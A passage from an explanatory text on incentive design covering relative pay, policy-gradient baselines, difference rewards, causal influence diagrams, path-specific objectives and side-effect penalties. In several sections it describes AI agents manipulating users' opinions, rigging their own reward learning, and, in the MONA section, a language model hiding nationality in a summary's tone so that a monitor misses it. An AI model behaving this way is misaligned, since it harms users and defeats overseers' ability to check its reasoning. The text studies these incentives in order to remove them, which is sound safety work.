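The first courier has no effect on x₂, but x₂ is still informative about e₁ once x₁ is known. If both couriers had a bad week, the holiday probably explains it. If only the first did, low effort becomes more likely. Subtracting one result from the other removes the holiday entirely:

x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂ + n₁ − n₂.

This is *relative performance evaluation*. It has a cost, because it replaces the shared shock with the other courier's private luck. Let the first courier's pay be β + α(x₁ − kx₂), where β is a fixed wage, α is the strength of the incentive and k is the share of the peer's result to subtract. If σ_s² and σ_n² are the variances of the shared and private shocks, the variance of the noise in x₁ − kx₂ is

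V = (1 − k)²σ_s² + (1 + k²)σ_n²,

which is smallest at k = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²). For linear contracts of this type, Holmström gives the best incentive as

α = 1 / (1 + r c″ V),

where r measures the agent's dislike of risk and c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. Take σ_s² = 3, σ_n² = 1 and r = 1, with effort costing the courier e²/2, so that c″ = 1 and the courier chooses effort equal to α.

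| Pay depends on | Noise variance V | Best α, and effort |
|---|---|---|
| own result | 4 | 0.20 |
| own result minus the peer's | 2 | 0.33 |
| own result minus ¾ of the peer's | 1.75 | 0.36 |
| own result minus the average of ten peers | 1.1 | 0.48 |

The subtraction makes the courier's pay less risky, so the principal can offer a stronger incentive. That incentive, not the subtraction itself, makes the courier work harder. But if private luck varies more than the shared shock, subtracting a single peer's whole result adds more noise than it removes.

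### The accounting rule and its exceptions

Accountants have an older and simpler rule, the *controllability principle*, under which managers are accountable only for what they control. Fischer (2010), in *The Application of the Controllability Principle and Managers’ Responses*, traces it to the American railroads, whose managers worked far from head office. In 1885 Charles Perkins, a railroad president, argued that a manager responsible for results needed nearly full power over the property that produced them. By 1965 the accounting scholar David Solomons considered it almost self-evident that an appraisal should ignore matters outside a division's control. "Control" here usually means the ability to affect something, which is closer to influence than to control in Garrabrant's sense.

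Rick Antle and Joel Demski showed in 1988 that this rule and the informativeness principle can conflict in two ways. The second courier's result belongs in the first courier's contract even though the first courier does not control it. Conversely, a householder can reduce expected burglary losses by fitting better locks, which prevent some burglaries, but the size of a particular loss does not belong in the insurance contract. Antle and Demski proposed a refined test, which Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, calls "conditional controllability". A measure passes if the agent's action affects the probabilities of its values *given the measures already in the contract*.

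Holmström thinks the accounting rule properly means that pay should depend on the most informative measure available. The agent's own result already includes the effects of outside factors, so anything correlated with those factors can help to remove their effects.

A measure can also be bad even when an employee fully controls it. Wells Fargo set its branches sales targets, and some managers met them by opening accounts without the customers' knowledge. The number of accounts was easy to fake partly because the managers could easily control it. Holmström reports that the accounts brought in about $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation.

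Companies often ignore the accounting rule. Fischer cites several studies that found it rarely applied, and one reason is that in a complicated business nobody can separate the controllable factors from the rest. In *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985), Baiman and Noel tried to explain why firms charge division managers for the cost of capacity that the managers did not choose. A company's interpretation of the rule can also change while the company is applying it. In *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?* (2026), Chua, Graaf and Kraus followed an organisation that alternated between narrow and broad readings of the principle as it redesigned its performance measures. The resulting system could not measure performance on complex environmental and social problems, although goals of that kind had prompted the redesign.

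### Baselines in machine learning

A learning algorithm has no dislike of risk, but luck still slows it down, because a lucky action looks like a good one. *Policy-gradient* methods, which Ronald Williams developed in a 1992 paper, adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions in proportion to the reward that follows. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, R the reward and b a *baseline* to subtract from it. After each action the algorithm changes the agent's parameters by a small multiple of

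(R − b) ∇ log π(a),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to those parameters. If b does not depend on the action, it has no effect on the average update:

Σ π(a) · b · ∇ log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to one.

Suppose a delivery robot rings the bell half the time and gets a reward of 11 if it rings and 10 if it does not. If one parameter sets the odds of ringing, ∇ log π is +½ when the robot rings and −½ when it does not.

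| Baseline | Update after ringing | Update after silence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −5 | +0.25 |
| 10 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 11 after ringing, 10 after silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three baselines give the same learning signal on average, but with very different amounts of noise. The last one depends on the action and removes the signal along with the noise.

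Some training methods for language models compare each answer with other answers to the same question. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao and colleagues introduced a method that has the model answer a question several times and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. A hard question lowers all the scores, so subtracting the average adjusts for difficulty. The average includes the answer's own score, but with n answers this only multiplies the difference between that score and the average of the others by 1 − 1/n. The model writes the answers independently, so one answer can't lower another's score.

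A policy-gradient baseline differs from relative pay because it changes only how the algorithm estimates the gradient. The target is still the original reward, even if the baseline depends on a situation that the agent's earlier actions helped to create. Subtracting a peer's result from someone's pay changes what that person is trying to maximise.

### Difference rewards

When many agents share one reward, each agent's contribution is lost among everyone else's. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed comparing the team's result with the result had the agent acted otherwise. If G is the team's result, aᵢ is agent i's action, a₋ᵢ is everyone else's actions and c is some fixed default action, such as doing nothing, agent i's *difference reward* is

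Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(c, a₋ᵢ).

They called an early version the "wonderful life" utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. If the other agents' actions do not depend on aᵢ, neither does the second term. Any change in aᵢ then changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount, so the agent cannot gain at the team's expense, and most of the noise from the other agents cancels.

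Suppose two robots survey sites A and B. Site A is worth 10, site B is worth 6, and surveying a site twice adds nothing. The second robot heads for A unless something stops it.

| What the first robot does | Team's result | Result without the first robot | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| surveys A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| surveys B | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| disables the second robot and surveys A | 10 | 0 | 10 |

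In the first two rows, the reward works as intended because it leads the robot to the site that nobody else will cover. But in the last row, the first robot earns the most by making itself indispensable, which leaves the team 6 worse off. The formula treats the second robot's inactivity as fixed, even though the first robot caused it.

As with the car with neglected brakes, the remedy is to start the comparison earlier. If the first robot had done nothing from the beginning, the second would have surveyed A, so the first robot earns 10 − 10 = 0 when it disables the second. This comparison requires a reliable model of what the second robot would have done. Designers face a similar choice of starting point when they set baselines for side effects.

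### The marginal gain from sabotage

People who earn more when a colleague does badly have the same temptation. Suppose the first courier can lower the second's result by an amount z, perhaps by "forgetting" to pass on a gate code. Under the contract above, the first courier's pay is

β + α(x₁ − k(x₂ − z)),

so one more unit of effort brings in α and one more unit of sabotage brings in αk. The courier sabotages up to the point where another unit would cost more than αk in trouble and risk. The comparison creates this incentive, since at k = 0 it disappears.

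Suppose sabotage is as easy as work, so that z costs z²/2, and that both couriers do it.

| Contract | Effort by each | Sabotage by each | Net output per courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| own result, α = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| minus ¾ of the peer's, α = 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| minus the peer's, α = 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The contract that best filtered out luck now cuts output by more than half. If the couriers can also help each other at the same cost, the best linear contract in this example has k = −1 and pays each courier an eighth of their combined result. The combined result is very noisy, with a variance of 14, but paying for it gives each courier as much reason to help as to work, and net output rises to 0.25.

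Edward Lazear studied this problem for promotions and prizes, where only the ranking matters. Suppose the winner of a two-person contest gets W₁ and the loser W₂. Sabotage and effort widen the gap between the two results in the same way, so between evenly matched rivals a unit of either is worth

(W₁ − W₂) · q,

where q is the probability density of a tie. With private luck as variable as in the courier example, q is about 0.28. If the prizes differ by $100, a little more work and a little more sabotage are each worth about $28 a unit. Narrowing the prize gap weakens both incentives. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that some compression of wages is efficient within a group whose members compete with each other. Comparing each courier with the average of ten peers is another remedy, because harming one of them then moves the average by only a tenth as much.

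Relative pay also gives colleagues a reason to agree to work less. If both couriers cut their effort equally, the difference between their results stays the same and neither loses pay. Glover explains that preventing such collusion can justify using a signal that fails even the refined accounting test. The best contract may pay an agent most when an audit finds that the agent worked and the other agent shirked, even though the audit of the other agent reveals nothing about the first one's effort. He also finds that contracts designed to work across many settings do not base pay on the comparison when two firms each know much less about the other's technology than about their own.

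### Evidence of sabotage and collusion

Sabotage is hard to study in workplaces because people hide it. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010) studies it in the laboratory with a real task. Participants stuffed and hand-addressed envelopes for half an hour. Some earned a piece rate of $1 an envelope, while others could also win a $25 prize for the highest output in their group. In some sessions participants assessed one another's work, so they could mark down a rival.

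The prize raised effort only when participants could not mark down their rivals' work. When they could, they undermined each other more under the tournament than under the piece rate, and they worked less because they expected their rivals to mark them down. Carpenter and colleagues also had an independent auditor rate the envelopes, and adjusting for quality made the tournament's results even worse because competitors tended to work more carelessly. The unfair ratings did damage by making people think effort was no longer worthwhile, not by destroying any envelopes.

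Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the effect of the prize gap in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009), using repeated laboratory tournaments. Effort and sabotage both rose with the gap, as Lazear's theory predicts. Participants did less damage when the instructions called it "sabotage", and also when the principal and agents could talk and agreed on flatter prizes. So the formula for the marginal gain predicts the right direction but leaves out people's reluctance to do something labeled as sabotage.

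Football leagues provided a natural experiment when they raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that Spanish teams responded by attacking more and fouling more, but scored no more goals overall.

The best-known field evidence of collusion comes from a British fruit farm, studied in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005). The pickers' rate per kilogram fell as the group's average productivity rose, so each fast picker lowered everyone's rate. When the farm switched to an ordinary piece rate, the average worker's productivity rose by at least half. Under the old scheme, workers had held back more when more of their friends were picking beside them, but only where they could see one another. This suggests they were enforcing a tacit agreement to work slowly rather than simply being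 kind.

### Pay for luck and the limits of filtering

If filtering out luck saves money, firms should do it for chief executives, whose results depend heavily on the economy. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan examined whether firms do this in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001). They measured luck by changes in oil prices, exchange rates and the average performance of a firm's industry. They estimated how much of a firm's performance these changes explained, then how pay responded to that part. Executives' pay rose as much for a dollar of performance that came from luck as for any other dollar.

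Bertrand and Mullainathan suspected that executives had gained control of the process that sets their pay. They found support for this in better-governed firms, which paid less for luck. Adding a large shareholder to the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 per cent. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn later found that executives gain more from good luck than they lose from bad luck, which is hard to explain if their contracts are efficient.

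But some pay for luck may be sensible. Paul Oyer has argued that rival firms offer executives more in a boom, so pay that rises with the industry keeps them from leaving. Holmström also objects to filtering itself. An oil executive cannot influence the world price of oil but does decide how much the firm drills, and therefore how much the price affects the firm. If the contract removed the whole effect of oil prices, the executive would have no financial reason to expand when prices were high or cut back when they were low. The contract should remove only the part of the luck that the agent is not supposed to respond to.

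The signal used for filtering must itself be outside the agent's influence. If pay depends on x − y, an action adds to expected pay in proportion to

(its effect on the expected value of x) − (its effect on the expected value of y).

Subtracting y leaves the agent's incentives unchanged only if the second term is zero for *every* action open to the agent, including actions the employer did not anticipate when writing the contract. A measure can satisfy the informativeness principle and still fail this test. For example, a colleague's sales can be excellent evidence about a shared market but also easy to sabotage. Causal diagrams make the test more systematic, but common sense is enough in simple cases, such as recognising that a courier cannot change the date of a public holiday. An industry average is safe to subtract for a firm with 1 per cent of the market, but a firm with 40 per cent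 can lower the average by starting a price war.

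## Incentives to influence inputs the agent was not meant to control

A robot or recommender system may affect many variables that also affect one another, so it can be hard to see which ones it has an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to identify them.

### Tracing a path to the payoff

In these diagrams, squares are decisions, diamonds are payoffs and circles are everything else. An arrow means one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe before it decides. To calculate with a diagram, a designer adds a function for each variable and probabilities for whatever the diagram leaves to chance.

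One of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a recommender system that chooses posts and earns a payoff for clicks. The posts affect clicks in two ways:

posts → clicks
posts → opinions → clicks

Suppose a week of balanced posts leaves users moderate, while a week of inflammatory posts polarises them. Users click on the following shares of posts.

| | Moderate users | Polarised users |
|---|---|---|
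| **Balanced posts** | 50% | 30% |
| **Inflammatory posts** | 40% | 70% |

Moderate users prefer balanced posts, but the recommender earns more by showing inflammatory ones, because these also change the users, which raises the click rate to 70 per cent instead of 50.

The definition of an *instrumental control incentive* isolates the part of the payoff that comes through one variable. Let X be the variable and U the payoff. Write X_d for the value X would have had if the agent had made some other decision d, and U(X_d) for the payoff if X took that value while the agent's real decision kept all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

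E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations depend on what the agent observed. In the example, the optimal policy is to show inflammatory posts. If users saw those posts but held the opinions that balanced posts would have left them with, they would click on 40 per cent instead of 70, so the recommender has an incentive to influence opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the payoff. Checking this requires no numbers. If the decision has no directed path to X, then X_d is the same as X, and if X has no directed path to the payoff, changing X does not affect the payoff. Conversely, wherever a path runs from the decision through X to the payoff, one can choose functions that make the payoff depend entirely on X.

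| Variable | Would controlling it help? | Can the posts change it? | Incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| users' original opinions | yes | no | no |
| recommender's model of those opinions | yes | no | no |
| opinions after seeing the posts | yes | yes | yes |
| clicks | yes | yes | yes |

The third column matters because agents would benefit from controlling many things they cannot influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that an earlier definition implied that every chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if the program has no way to do so.

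The test shows which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are, and it is reliable only if the diagram has the right arrows. If the designer forgets the arrow from posts to opinions, the test will miss a possible incentive to use posts to influence opinions.

Everitt and colleagues also use the test to redesign the recommender. They reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward. In the example, the model would predict a click rate of 50 per cent for balanced posts and 40 per cent for inflammatory ones, so the recommender would show balanced posts. But the model has to predict what the user would click on before the recommender changed their opinions. If the designers trained it on users who had already spent a week with inflammatory posts, it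 would predict 30 and 70 per cent, and the recommender would go back to inflammatory posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if the user saw it on its own.

### Incentives and intentions

People often say that a recommender "tries" to change its users. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure of getting it anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would still burn down the garage even if the car were certain to be destroyed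 anyway.

The full definition of intent also covers agents with several reasons and outcomes that depend on chance. Suppose a recommender earns a payoff whenever somebody watches, and some users fall asleep with the app running. The recommender does not intend the viewing that happens while they sleep, because it would have happened whatever the recommender showed.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same path test as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its payoff. But intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while the incentive concerns what optimal policies could gain or lose through the outcome.

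Intention can also be tested behaviourally, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the far right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused once the user claimed to know them already. Read naively, that change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user the instructions.

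### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the path test into a general method for removing incentives. It is meant for *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. Perhaps nobody is entitled to rank people's political opinions from best to worst. Trading software should not deliberately move the market price, because the law may forbid it. If the delicate part is the mechanism that computes the reward, penalizing the agent for tampering with it may not help, because the agent could also remove the penalty.

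Let Z be the delicate state, a an action the agent is considering and ā a default action. The *path-specific objective* scores each action by

E[U(a, Z_ā)].

This is the payoff the action would bring if the delicate state developed as it would under the default. When the delicate state is opinions, the recommender's scores are as follows.

| Objective | Balanced posts | Inflammatory posts | Choice |
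|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary clicks | 50% | 70% | inflammatory |
| opinions as after balanced posts | 50% | 40% | balanced |
| opinions as after inflammatory posts | 30% | 70% | inflammatory |

The last row shows why the default matters. The recommender gains nothing there by changing opinions, because the score holds them fixed, but it still shows the posts that polarise people. This could happen if a company used its existing recommender as the default.

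The same calculation stops the delivery robot from leaning its parcel against the door. If the score uses the door openings that would have happened without the robot, blocking the door does not excuse a missed delivery. But this way of scoring also removes the robot's reason to ring the bell. Suppose that, with the earlier mix of residents, the fire alarm would bring out the same people as the bell. The robot's score is the chance that the door opens.

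| Effects that count towards the score | Keep quiet | Ring the bell | Set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| all effects | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| none that pass through the door's opening | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| all except those of the alarm on the door | 20% | 90% | 20% |

Since the definition works on individual arrows, a designer can remove the path from the alarm to the door and keep the path from the bell. This solves a problem left open by best-effort synthesis and the ranking of cooperation levels, which both favoured the alarm. Somebody still has to recognise the alarm as a separate path and decide that it is unacceptable.

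#### Choosing and estimating the default

Real agents act many times, so the designer must forecast how the delicate state would develop under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

| Method | Assumed future of the delicate state | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| policy baseline | what would happen under a trusted default policy | the designer can simulate the whole system |
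| state baseline | what a rule for its natural development predicts | the designer knows how it usually changes |
| fixed state | it stays as it is now | it changes little |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled. In every case the forecast must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because that would restore the path. If the designer forecasts the state under the agent's own policy and includes the real effects of its actions, the result is the ordinary objective.

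### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1. A short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can barge the person into the river without penalty and then take the short route.

The delicate state is the person's position. With the fixed-state method, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path. Barging therefore gains nothing, and the agent takes the long route. The last column below adds a penalty of 11 for barging to represent what the designer cares about but left out of the reward.

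| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | barges, then takes the short route | 10 | −1 |
| path-specific | takes the long route | 1 | 1 |
| path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | usually takes the long route, but takes the short one if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident, then sees that the path is clear and uses it. A rule against ever taking the short route would prevent it from doing so. This flexibility distinguishes the method from penalties for changing the world. But the agent has no more reason to pull the person out of the river than to push them in, because the objective ignores good influence on the delicate state as well as bad.

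Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for barging would solve this toy problem. They intend their method for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

### Recommenders that change their users

Their larger experiment builds on *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning what its users like, but also by making them easier to predict or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

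Krueger and colleagues distinguish incentives that are merely present from those a learning algorithm can discover. If training rewards only the current step, an algorithm may never learn that today's posts make users more predictable tomorrow. They call such an incentive *hidden* and study how changes in training can reveal it.

One test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by ½ in the current round but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards should therefore defect, and simple learners did. Population-based training runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With this added, many learners cooperated, although the rewards were the same. Learners that cooperated did better over time, so they were copied more often.

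Cooperation also arose without a longer time horizon. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, was set to ignore future rewards but still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs without any population. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it tended to receive good rewards while cooperating and wrongly attributed them to the current move.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the later benefits of its actions go to another learner. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of simple learners, although cooperation could still reach 20 per cent with small populations and very frequent replacement. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests change faster and further.

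Farquhar and colleagues reran that simulation with path-specific objectives. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and small neural networks chose which articles to show. Users became more loyal to the service when they clicked, and more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, since earning loyalty through good service is acceptable. They changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it counted the clicks users would have made with baseline preferences.

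Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences. They did not change the drift in loyalty or meaningfully reduce accuracy. The policy baseline, which simulated random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. Each baseline added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

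Preferences also drifted under path-specific objectives. They drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it speeds up this drift without any incentive to do so.

### Earlier remedies as special cases

Several earlier proposals also evaluate an agent as if some part of the world had developed without its influence. The clearest example is an agent that must learn its own objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose the easier goal by choosing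 whom to ask.

They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it expects to learn. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. If μ is the environment, h the agent's history and R a reward function, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

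P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over possible environments. If the parents always agree, for example, either one's answer reveals the same fact.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program can choose before the toss to swap its goal from winning to losing. Whether or not it swaps, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process that sets the goal is unriggable. The program still has an incentive to swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

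An agent can avoid these problems by using the answer it *would* have received under a default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare two ways of telling an agent to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever somebody will write there in an hour can write its own reward function. It gains nothing by forging the message if the instruction instead refers to what somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on.

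The test used a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1.

| What the parents will say | Ordinary learner's true score | Counterfactual learner's true score |
|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | 9.5 | 9.9 |
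| both "doctor", known in advance | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| each answer equally likely and independent | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking, because it gives the banker's reward half the weight until it asks. It takes the money, which is worth nothing to a doctor. In the third, it asks the father, who is nearer but often wrong about what the mother wants.

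Farquhar and colleagues interpret this and other proposals as versions of their method.

| Proposal | What the agent's score holds at a default | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| frozen preference model | users' preferences | fixed state |
| evaluating future plans with the current reward function | the reward function | fixed state |
| counterfactual rewards | the reward function | default policy |
| uninfluenceable reward learning | the result of learning | default policy |
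| context swapping | the environment a learner meets next | restricted version of a policy baseline |

Context swapping fits least well. Learners eventually return to environments they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies of the environment also diverge, so they no longer show what would have happened from the learner's current situation.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that uninfluenceable learning has a serious drawback. Designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. Designers may have to give up some ability to correct the agent later so that it has no reason to manipulate their corrections.

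### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But they also point out that if the content that most interests a user happens to radicalise that user, an agent will radicalise people just by showing them what interests them.

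Research since then gives some reason to doubt that preferences are stable. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when the recommendations are random. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a platform that keeps showing a user articles with the same position u₀ on some issue. If the user starts at x₀ and always clicks, the user's opinion approaches

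η x₀ + (1 − η) u₀,

where η depends on the model's parameters. With η = 0.4, somebody who starts fully against a policy, at −1, and sees only articles fully in favour, at +1, ends up mildly in favour at 0.2. The platform's choice is fixed, so this drift requires no incentive. A user who gradually uses the platform less returns to the original opinion, which suggests that stability depends partly on what users do.

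Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise a deeper objection. They review evidence that people form many preferences through interaction, including by answering questions about them. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. If preferences form this way, there may be no untouched preference for a designer to freeze or use as a default. Kanwal and Tran would instead govern how AI systems shape preferences, so that the changes are ones people endorse on reflection. That would cover unintended drift, but someone would have to judge which changes are acceptable, which path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

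### Quantities that no experiment can measure

Even with a sound default and a stable state, the designer may be unable to calculate the path-specific score. Suppose today's posts affect how often people visit, and visits affect both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. The designer then has to work out the clicks from the visits that the actual posts would cause, and the opinions from the visits that the default posts would have caused. Both sets of visits must be for the same people in the same circumstances, but an experiment can show each person only one set of posts.

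Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. In a simulation, the designer can identify them by rerunning it with the same random events. Outside a simulation, the designer needs extra assumptions. A poor estimate does not restore the incentive as long as the estimate is independent of the agent's action, but it can still make the agent choose badly, as with the recommender that has an inflammatory default.

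Recent work on causality has clarified which of these quantities cannot be measured. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates the facts that experiments can test from the counterfactual assumptions that an analyst has to choose. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives the example of the probability that physical activity causes diabetes in someone who would not otherwise get it. No trial can measure this, because nobody can be both active and inactive, so a researcher can only assume a value such as zero. Raghavan and Bareinboim published an algorithm in 2025 that can check in advance whether a given quantity is measurable. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) builds on their work to determine which counterfactuals the available physical operations can sample. A designer could therefore learn before training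 whether a path-specific score depends on data or on an assumption.

The diagram itself can also be wrong. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) proposes an algorithm that draws the payoff part of an influence diagram from a causal graph and a description of what the decision-maker values. This makes drawing that part less arbitrary, but the designer still has to supply the causal graph and decide which variables are delicate.

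### Cutting the path through later steps

An agent that acts many times can use early actions to make later rewards easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the path test to this problem in reinforcement learning. Its method trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary training gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas under MONA later states have no path to the score for the current action.

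In one experiment, a language model first summarised each loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the monitor did not catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

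The incentive came back when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They ran each summary through a frozen copy of the decision-maker and rewarded the result. Because the reward again depended on what happened after the summary, the model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to come from the overseer's forecast, so the agent may miss good strategies that the overseer does not recognise as good. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look useful to the overseer.

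## Penalties for change that lead an agent to suppress other causes

A path-specific objective protects only the parts of the world that a designer has marked as delicate. A robot that works in people's homes could damage thousands of things, and nobody can list them all. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on *side effects*, so that the designer describes the task and the agent loses reward for whatever else it changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

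r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is a *reference state*. d measures how much the two states differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The agent still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it walks around a vase if knocking it over would save only a step or two.

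The penalty depends on how much the world differs from the reference state, regardless of what caused the difference. If the reference is the world as the agent found it, the penalty also covers changes caused by other people, machines and the weather. The agent can avoid that part of the penalty by preventing those changes.

### A meal on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues show this in a small grid world. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, towards a person who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. But once the person has eaten, nothing can restore the starting state. An agent penalized when the starting state can't be restored will take the sushi off the belt. This behavior is called *interference*.

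One remedy is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person eats in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for the meal. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted, so the agent is penalized for as long as the real vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Undoing the intended effects of one's own work in this way is called *offsetting*.

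*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third reference point, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once. The reference at the next step already contains the rescued vase, so putting the vase back does not reduce the penalty.

| Reference point | What the agent's world is compared with | Bad incentive |
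|---|---|---|
| starting state | the world when the agent began | interference |
| inaction | the world now, had the agent never acted | offsetting |
| stepwise inaction | the world now, had the agent not acted at this step | no reason to undo harm already set in motion |

### Relative reachability, by hand

The designer also has to choose d. A simple choice is the difficulty of getting back to the reference state, but this reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead ask how many states the agent can still reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get from x to y, and otherwise a number that shrinks by a factor γ_r for each step the trip takes. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states x in the set S:

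d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

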